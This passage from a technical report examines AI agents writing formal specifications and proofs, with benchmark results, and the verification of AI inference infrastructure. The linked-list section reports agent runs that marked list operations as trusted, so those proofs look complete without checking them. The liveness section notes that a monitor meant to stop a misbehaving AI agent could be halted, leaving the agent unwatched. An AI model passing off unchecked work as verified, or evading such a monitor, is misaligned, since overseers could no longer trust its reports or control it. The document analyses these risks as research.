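seL4 supports Kleppmann here, since its two specifications took half a person-year and the proofs between them and the code took 11. But its team designed the kernel and the specifications together. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* points out that developers of ordinary systems rarely have a formal specification and often have many informal ones, such as manuals, slides, tests and whatever the system currently does. Someone has to decide which of these is right when they disagree.

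People also discover what a specification must include by trying to use it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their system-call specifications were too weak to prove the theorem about `echo`. They discovered the problems one at a time and made many revisions, each taking around an hour. Proofs took little effort, so when the researchers were unsure about a rough specification, they had an agent try to prove it. They expected the attempt to fail and learned from the failure which cases they had got wrong.

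### OSVBench: specifications for system calls

Kleppmann suggests that agents could help translate informal requirements into formal ones. *OSVBENCH*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, tests a version of this on Hyperkernel, an operating-system kernel that Z3 verifies automatically. The benchmark has 245 tasks, five for each of 49 system calls. Each task gives the model an English description of the call and its C code. In 196 tasks the code contains one to five inserted bugs, so a model that just restates the code will write a wrong specification.

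Each prompt is 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long and includes the hardware assumptions, the Python classes that describe the kernel's state, and five other system calls with their correct specifications. The model must write a Python function that defines when the target system call succeeds and how it changes the state. To grade the answer, the verifier checks several versions of the kernel, including buggy ones, against both the model's specification and a correct one written by people. The answer passes if both specifications give the same result for every version.

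The table gives success rates in percent for one attempt. The last column shows how often the specification failed to run at all.

| Model | All tasks | Tasks with correct code | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 55.1 | 63.3 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 46.5 | 51.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.9 | 46.9 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8 | 42.9 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 42.9 | 35.1 |
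| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.2 | 34.7 | 42.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 24.1 | 22.5 | 66.5 |
| o1 | 23.7 | 28.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.5 | 22.5 | 44.9 |
| o3-mini | 22.0 | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 10.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 86.1 |

All five models tested scored zero without the example specifications. Error messages helped little. GPT-4o repaired 15 percent of its wrong specifications on a second try and under 2 percent of the remaining ones on a third.

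These models are old, and newer ones do much better. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026) tested nine models, with and without a 519-line guide to translating Hyperkernel's C code into specifications.

| Model | Without guide | With guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.2 | 76.3 |
| Devstral 2 | 48.2 | 80.0 |
| Nova Premier | 43.7 | 58.8 |
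| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.8 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3 | 38.8 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5 | 40.4 |

The guide supplies facts that the models often got wrong. For example, the processor's page tables store shifted page numbers, while those for devices store plain byte addresses, and Opus 4.6 had used the processor's formula for both. Chang and Li compare the guide to a textbook because it contains no complete answers. But they wrote it after studying the correct specifications of all 49 calls, which would be impossible for a kernel that has no specifications yet. The 74.7 percent is therefore the better estimate for new code, although even in that test the models were given five correct examples from the same kernel.

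Chang and Li's paper also shows how easily readers misjudge a specification. In one example, a process may receive a message if it has named no particular sender (0) or has named the current process. Opus 4.6 wrote this as "the named sender is 0 or the current process". Chang and Li call this wrong and correct it to "if the named sender is not 0, it is the current process". The two statements are equivalent, so the error must have been somewhere else.

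A developer with a new kernel has no correct specifications to check a model's output against, like those used to grade a benchmark. If the model got a quarter of the specifications wrong, the developer would have to find out which ones.

### Fewer assumptions in linked lists

Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, studied how much agents leave unproved when they write both the specification and the proof. They started from 11 Rust implementations of a doubly linked list that share one informal description of eight operations. Claude, working interactively on a version that stores its nodes in an array, first produced a specification with 75 `assume` statements. Several rounds of prompting reduced that number to 11.

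The team turned this experience into a *skill*, a folder of instructions and reference material that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It tells the agent to work in seven steps:

1. Analyse the code and the informal description.
2. Map each requirement to a Verus construct.
3. Write the specification.
4. Add invariants to loops and recursive functions.
5. Check that the code establishes the property in question.
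6. Classify and fix errors.
7. Report real bugs with a counterexample.

Every clause of a specification must trace back to a requirement, and the agent must never weaken a specification to hide a bug. Where code uses raw pointers or a library that Verus cannot analyze, the agent may trust functions without proof but must document this.

The team tried the skill on three of the implementations. The property to prove was that following the links forward from the first node reaches the last, and following them backward from the last reaches the first. "Axioms" are functions or lemmas that Verus accepts without proof.

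| Implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max, told to prove everything | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Array | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

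In the last two runs, the agent marked most or all of the operations that change the list as trusted, so the proof checker would not catch a bug in them. These runs would look perfect if we counted only `assume` statements. The two runs without assumptions of either kind also differ in strength. The longer proof establishes which nodes are in the list and which come first and last, but little about the order of the others. The shorter one specifies the exact order after each operation. A reader noticed this difference, which a script that counts assumptions would miss.

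All four array runs used the same skill, so the model clearly mattered. The study doesn't show how much the skill helped, because the table has no runs without it.

### When one theorem makes weak specifications harmless

Reviewing every specification by hand would use up much of the time that agents save. As the xv6 project showed, a theorem about the whole system can make most of that review unnecessary. Suppose `find_free` has the weak `ensures` clause, and `new_process` writes a new record into the slot that `find_free` returns. If the final theorem requires that running processes be safe from interference, the proof of `new_process` has to show that the slot was free. The weak clause doesn't guarantee this, so the proof fails and the agent has to restore the missing line. The contradictory precondition would also make the proof fail, because `new_process` could never satisfy it. If a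 weak specification breaks no proof, the final theorem didn't depend on the missing part.

This does not work for assumptions. If `find_free` is marked as trusted, `new_process` verifies even though the slot may be in use. In Rocq, an automatic report of the axioms that the main theorem depends on, like the one in the xv6 project, would list such an assumption.

The theorem also has to cover all the code that matters. A library with unverified callers has no such theorem, so people need to read the specification of every function it offers. Even where there is one, it guarantees only the properties it states. The xv6 theorem does not require processes to make progress, so a scheduler specification that let a process wait forever could go unnoticed. People still have to read the final theorem and its definitions closely, because a theorem can be vacuous, as the xv6 project's crash-safety theorem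 was.

For xv6, this reading is manageable because one can describe what should appear on a console without describing the kernel. Other software may have no comparably short description. Galois gives the example of a web browser. Its real top-level specification might be a collection of user stories, which are informal accounts of what people want to do with the browser and are typically very hard to express in logic.

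## What the results say about verifying AI infrastructure

A request to a hosted language model depends on many layers of software and hardware. An inference server collects requests and runs code on GPUs. It loads the model's weights from a storage system, and a cluster controller decides which machines run which servers. Each machine runs an operating system with device drivers, often inside a virtual machine that a hypervisor isolates from other customers' machines. All of this software runs on processors and devices that have their own firmware. A fault in any layer can stop the service, and a fault in most of them can also expose the weights or users' conversations.

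Several verified systems resemble parts of this infrastructure. AWS separates virtual machines on its Graviton5 processors with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust program designed for verification. The AWS announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports about 260,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) verifies a module that protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor that runs it. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) studies the AMD hardware feature that module relies on. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic, can prove which model produced a reply.

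| Layer | Verified or analysed system | What the work covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | AMD SEV-SNP's software interface | A formal model of the interface | The chip and its firmware code |
| Hypervisor | Nitro Isolation Engine | Correct behaviour; guests' data stay secret and intact | Other processors; hardware effects outside its model |
| Confidential virtual machine | VeriSMo | Correct behaviour; secrecy and integrity under a hostile hypervisor | The guest operating system; denial of service; physical attacks |
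| Operating system and drivers | seL4, xv6, Atmosphere | Agreement with a specification, or correct console output for xv6 | GPU drivers; most features of Linux |
| Cluster controllers | Anvil | The cluster eventually reaches the desired state | Kubernetes itself |
| Storage of model weights | IronKV and the Storage projects | Correct protocol steps; consistent data after a crash | Secrecy of the stored data |
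| Inference server and GPU code | FlashProve | A protocol for proving which model gave a reply | The server, the GPU code and the program that writes the proofs |

These proofs don't combine into one verified stack, because the Nitro Isolation Engine runs on Arm processors, VeriSMo on AMD's and xv6 on RISC-V, and each proof uses its own model of the hardware.

### VeriSMo: protecting a virtual machine from its host

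Normally a hypervisor can read all the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so customers have to trust the cloud provider. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor encrypts the memory and keeps a table of each physical page's owner. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents confidential inference as a way to secure both model weights and users' data.

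The hypervisor still assigns the memory and can interrupt the virtual machine at any time. On AMD's SEV-SNP hardware, a small security module therefore runs inside the virtual machine at the highest privilege level, above the guest operating system, and checks each page of memory before accepting it. VeriSMo is one such module, written in Rust and verified with Verus. It also manages keys and produces *attestation reports*, signed statements of what software is running.

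Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker controls everything outside the virtual machine, and they don't trust the guest operating system either. Their proof has two parts. The first uses an abstract machine that includes whatever a hostile hypervisor might do between two of VeriSMo's steps, and shows that secrets stay safe as long as every hardware operation meets certain preconditions. In the second, Verus checks that VeriSMo's code always meets those preconditions.

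The proof revealed a bug that is hard to find by testing. In this attack, the guest operating system and the hypervisor work together to steal the module's secret key:

1. The guest has the module share page G with the hypervisor. The module records that G is shared.
2. The hypervisor maps G to the physical page that holds the module's key.
3. The guest has the module make G private again. The module accepts the page and gives the guest access to it, so the guest can read the key.

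The code held a lock on the guest's memory, but a hypervisor can ignore the lock. The hardware detects the swap only if the module later tries to use the key's page at its old address. The fix is to erase the page before giving it to the guest. AMD's module had the same flaw, which AMD fixed after Zhou and colleagues reported it in May 2023. An early version of COCONUT SVSM, the project that replaced AMD's module, still contained the faulty code.

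VeriSMo's guarantee depends on its hardware model, Verus, the Rust compiler and a cryptographic library that others had verified. VeriSMo contains 32 blocks of unsafe Rust, compared with 150 in AMD's module and 235 in COCONUT.

### seL4 as a confidential guest

Even when the security module is verified, the guest usually runs Linux, whose drivers run inside a very large kernel. *Improving Confidential Computing with seL4* (Weidinger, 2025) proposes replacing Linux with seL4, which runs drivers as ordinary programs with limited access. Weidinger changed how seL4 sets up encrypted memory and added a handler for the exceptions through which a confidential guest communicates with its hypervisor. These changes were roughly enough to run a "Hello World" program.

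By the 2026 seL4 Summit, Weidinger had also replaced the complex firmware and bootloader inside the virtual machine with a minimal bootloader. Remote attestation, which lets a customer check from a distance what software is running, was still in development. The proposed uses are small services such as key storage and network gateways.

seL4's reputation as a verified kernel only partly applies here. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the 64-bit x86 version has a proof of functional correctness but no proofs of integrity or confidentiality. Weidinger's changes would need proofs of their own. The existing proofs also assume that memory behaves as the hardware model predicts, with no hostile hypervisor of the kind Zhou and colleagues had to model.

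### From benchmark scores to infrastructure

Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94 percent of the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks. To conclude from such scores that agents can make AI infrastructure secure, one needs five premises:

1. The infrastructure's code resembles the benchmarks.
2. Specifications exist for it.
3. Its size is manageable.
4. Proofs survive updates.
5. The properties people prove are the ones security needs.

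The benchmark code most resembles AI infrastructure in the lower layers, where page tables, memory allocators and access checks appear in both the benchmarks and hypervisors. The benchmark systems were all written for Verus, but xv6 and the libraries that Claude proved crash-free were not, so agents can also handle some ordinary code.

Servers also differ from these systems in having many processor cores. seL4's proofs cover only one core, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multicore proof as work in progress. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes the lack of a multicore proof to missing methods for reasoning about concurrent systems. The xv6 proof, which covers eight cores, has since shown that this obstacle can be overcome for a small kernel. At the seL4 Summit, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney called seL4's use in large servers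 underexplored and presented a prototype that starts, stops and moves services while the system runs.

None of the verification benchmarks described so far contains GPU code. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that even FlashProve's developers tested their C++ and GPU programs rather than proving them correct.

### Which layers have specifications

The specification for isolation is short: one virtual machine can neither read nor change another's private data. Specifying what an inference server should do is harder. "Return the model's output" is ambiguous because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the output can depend on the order of additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. GPUs can add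 numbers in different orders from one run to the next, and a small difference in the result can change which word the model picks. A specification has to fix the order or state how much variation is acceptable.

Even seL4's specification lacks facts that programs running on the kernel rely on. Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved that the abstract specification agrees with the reference manual, which describes in English what each system call does. Agreement is hardest to prove for calls that wait. When a program calls `Recv` and no signal is ready, the kernel suspends it, and any number of unrelated events may follow before another program sends the signal. The proof has to combine all of these into one statement about what the caller sees when `Recv` returns. Sison reports that such proofs are almost complete for a few cases, and knows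 of no earlier kernel project that attempted them for calls that wait on another program.

### Two ratios applied to a million lines

The seL4 and xv6 proofs lead to very different estimates of how much proof a larger codebase would need. The seL4 code count comes from Klein and colleagues and excludes assembly code.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof and related files | 200,000 | 1,597,440 |
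| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Proof for a million lines of code | 23 million | 240 million |

Agents can already produce this much text. The crash proofs for open-source libraries total 180 million lines, though across 239 separate proofs. Checking 240 million lines would also be feasible. Rocq checks the xv6 proof in 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so if checking time grew in proportion to length, it would take a little over eight days.

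But neither ratio is a forecast for other projects. The xv6 figure includes generated files, proofs about user programs and a general theory of RISC-V hardware, much of which a second project could reuse. The ratio is 109 if we count only the kernel's specifications and proofs. The ratio also depends on the tool and on what people prove. VeriSMo needed only about two lines of specification and proof per line of code, in addition to a reusable machine model. The Lean translation of the xv6 proof is half as long as the original, although it proves the same theorem.

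The ratios also assume that proof grows in proportion to code, but evidence from Isabelle projects suggests that effort grows with the square of size. This assumption matters more than the choice of ratio. The two xv6 researchers spent at most 0.56 person-years, and a million lines is 150 times the size of xv6. A million lines would therefore take 84 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size (150 × 0.56) and 12,600 if it grew with the square (150² × 0.56). The real figure depends largely on how well the code divides into independent parts.

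*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses the quadratic rule to suggest what to verify first. It starts from 20 person-years for seL4's roughly 10,000 lines and treats a three- to tenfold speed-up from AI as the most plausible over the next few years. It concludes that most projects should stay well below 500,000 lines. Its candidates include Firecracker, the 50,000-line program that runs AWS's small virtual machines, and KVM, the 150,000-line hypervisor in Linux.

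The xv6 project has already exceeded the predicted speed-up. By the same formula, a kernel of its size would take 8.9 person-years without AI, about 16 times the effort the two researchers put in. Part of the difference comes from existing tools and their unusual expertise. If the quadratic rule holds, a 16-fold speed-up lets a team verify only four times as much code with the same effort.

### Proofs that have to survive updates

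Companies change their inference software often, and a proof about an old version guarantees little about a new one. Agents repaired the xv6 proofs after all 26 source updates, in a median of 35 minutes. This is encouraging, but xv6 is a small teaching kernel, and the researchers proving it correct also controlled its code. For inference software, a new GPU or a new way of batching requests could require changes to the specification as well as the code.

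Isolation can reduce this work. ABB, which makes control systems for power grids, is evaluating seL4 for running safety-critical functions and less critical services on the same hardware. At the seL4 Summit, Philipp Scholl of ABB described a mechanism for updating the less critical services without violating the assumptions behind the certified functions. Similarly, an operator could replace an inference server every day without changing the hypervisor's proof, as long as the proof doesn't rely on any assumptions about the server.

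### Timing channels

A program can leak a secret through timing, even if no other program can read its memory. Suppose programs T and S take turns on one processor core, and T holds a secret bit. If the bit is 1, T fills the core's cache (its small, fast memory) with its own data. Otherwise, it does nothing. S then times its own memory accesses. If they are slow, T has displaced S's data from the cache, so S can infer that the bit is 1.

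seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover this. Researchers at UNSW are trying to extend it with *time protection*, which applies one of two methods to every part of the processor that can affect timing. The operating system can divide the part, so that T and S never share it, or clear it before each switch. The clearing itself must always take the same time. If it took 3 microseconds for a nearly empty cache and 8 for a full one, S could learn the bit from the delay. The operating system therefore has to wait until 8 microseconds have passed in both cases.

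Operating systems can divide the large caches that cores share, but they have to clear the smaller ones inside each core, and most processors lack the instructions to do this. Sison cites a 2019 evaluation in which x86 and two Arm platforms had no instruction for clearing many of these parts of the core. On x86, clearing the first-level cache also meant clearing every other level, which is too slow. Cheshire, a RISC-V research platform, now has an instruction that clears all the state inside a core and then waits until a set time. Its largest cache can also be divided into partitions of different sizes and cleared one partition at a time.

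The proof is unfinished. The work used to break many of seL4's existing proofs, but at the 2026 seL4 Summit Sison reported that a new approach had removed the main cause. The finished proof would apply only to processors with the required features. A cloud customer using an ordinary x86 server can avoid some of these leaks by not sharing the machine, but no seL4 theorem rules them out.

### Devices, physical access and liveness

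Many devices, including GPUs, can read and write a computer's main memory without going through the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that such devices must be absent or well behaved. If a faulty driver lets a GPU overwrite the kernel, the proofs no longer apply. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can access, could prevent this, but seL4's verified configurations don't cover it.

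Verifying the driver requires a precise description of the device. At the seL4 Summit, Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois described how a team verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C, which required reconstructing a model of the device from its data sheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW warned that data sheets are often wrong or incomplete, and is instead deriving verified specifications from the hardware source code of an open chip. Outsiders can't do this for a GPU whose design is secret, so its manufacturer would have to take part.

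These proofs don't cover physical attacks either. Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude them, and seL4's proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. This is a serious gap in protecting model weights, because some of the people who might steal them work in data centres.

Most of the proofs also omit liveness, the guarantee that a system keeps making progress. A hypervisor can stop running a virtual machine that contains VeriSMo, and no software inside can prevent that. This doesn't reveal any weights, but if the virtual machine contains a monitor that is supposed to interrupt a misbehaving AI agent, the agent could continue unwatched. Anvil's controller proof does establish a form of liveness, assuming the cluster's messages and machines eventually behave well enough.

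### FlashProve: checking the reply instead of the server

Some properties can be checked without verifying the inference server. Anthropic's FlashProve, released on November 2, 2026, lets a customer check which model produced a reply, even if the provider is dishonest. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes its parts.

1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a 6.5-megabyte fingerprint that ties it to those weights without revealing them.
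2. For each request, a program called the prover generates a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the reply.
3. The customer runs another program, the verifier, which checks the proof against the commitment.

The developers proved three properties of the protocol in Lean. *Soundness* means a false claim has almost no chance of passing the check. *Completeness* means an honest proof passes. *Zero knowledge* means the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

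There are two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one is written in C++ and has no such proof, but it agreed with the Lean version on every test. The prover is also unverified. This matters little to the customer, because soundness holds against any prover, including a malicious one. The provider has more at risk, because zero knowledge holds only if the prover follows the protocol. For example, if a bug made the prover reuse random numbers that should be fresh, its proofs might pass the check and still leak information about the weights.

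Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. *Sable* lists a machine-checked protocol as future work for its own system, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, reports 696 machine-checked definitions and theorems with no `sorry`. Neither fact shows that the code matches the protocol.

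The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. To make the output exact, they replaced the model's usual arithmetic with integer arithmetic. This solves the specification problem by changing the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A provider would have to serve the integer model or accept the weaker guarantee of a looser check.

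The other obstacle is the computing resources that proofs require. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. With that much overhead, a provider might prove only a random sample of replies, which the customer chooses after the provider has answered.

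FlashProve doesn't protect the weights from theft or keep users' prompts private. An attacker could copy both from the server without making any reply incorrect, and every proof would still pass.

### Isolating components first, or the whole stack

The argument for verifying small isolating components first is that they limit the damage from bugs elsewhere. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, and verifying it seems out of reach for now. A hypervisor's isolation layer is far smaller, changes less often and has a specification that people can read. If its proof holds, a bug in one customer's Linux can't expose another customer's data.

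Adoption is also easier if the organisation that runs a component verifies it, as AWS did. Verified code written for other organisations can struggle to find users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol behind secure websites. Its developers worked on it for ten years, but few people use it, partly because applications written for the popular OpenSSL library would need rewriting. Regulation may help adoption. June Andronick of Proofcraft reported at the seL4 Summit that a draft European security standard for operating systems now includes formal verification as a way to meet some of its requirements.

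Isolation doesn't protect anything from the software inside the boundary. An inference server needs access to the weights, so an attacker who takes over the server can read them without crossing any boundary, and can send them out if the server has a network connection. Verified isolation could block that connection or restrict it to a small gateway, but the gateway would then have to distinguish replies from stolen weights.

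Whole-stack proofs address the gaps between components. VeriSMo's bug arose from an interaction between the module, the guest and the hypervisor, and seL4's missing facts about `Recv` matter only when someone tries to verify a program that uses it. Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued in a keynote at the seL4 Summit that a whole system can remain unpredictable even when each component behaves as proven. The theorem about xv6's console and DeepMind's proof for Signal show that a proof can connect a high-level goal to machine instructions. Such a proof for an inference server would also need a model of the GPU and a precise statement of what the server may send to whom.

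A sensible first whole-stack target is therefore a smaller program, such as a service that stores the key to encrypted weights and releases it only to a machine whose attestation report matches an approved list. Its main theorem would be short, it would need no GPU, and it could run on seL4 in a confidential virtual machine, much like the key storage that Weidinger suggests. An agent could plausibly prove a program of this size correct today. But once the service releases the key, the weights are only as safe as the unverified server that receives them.
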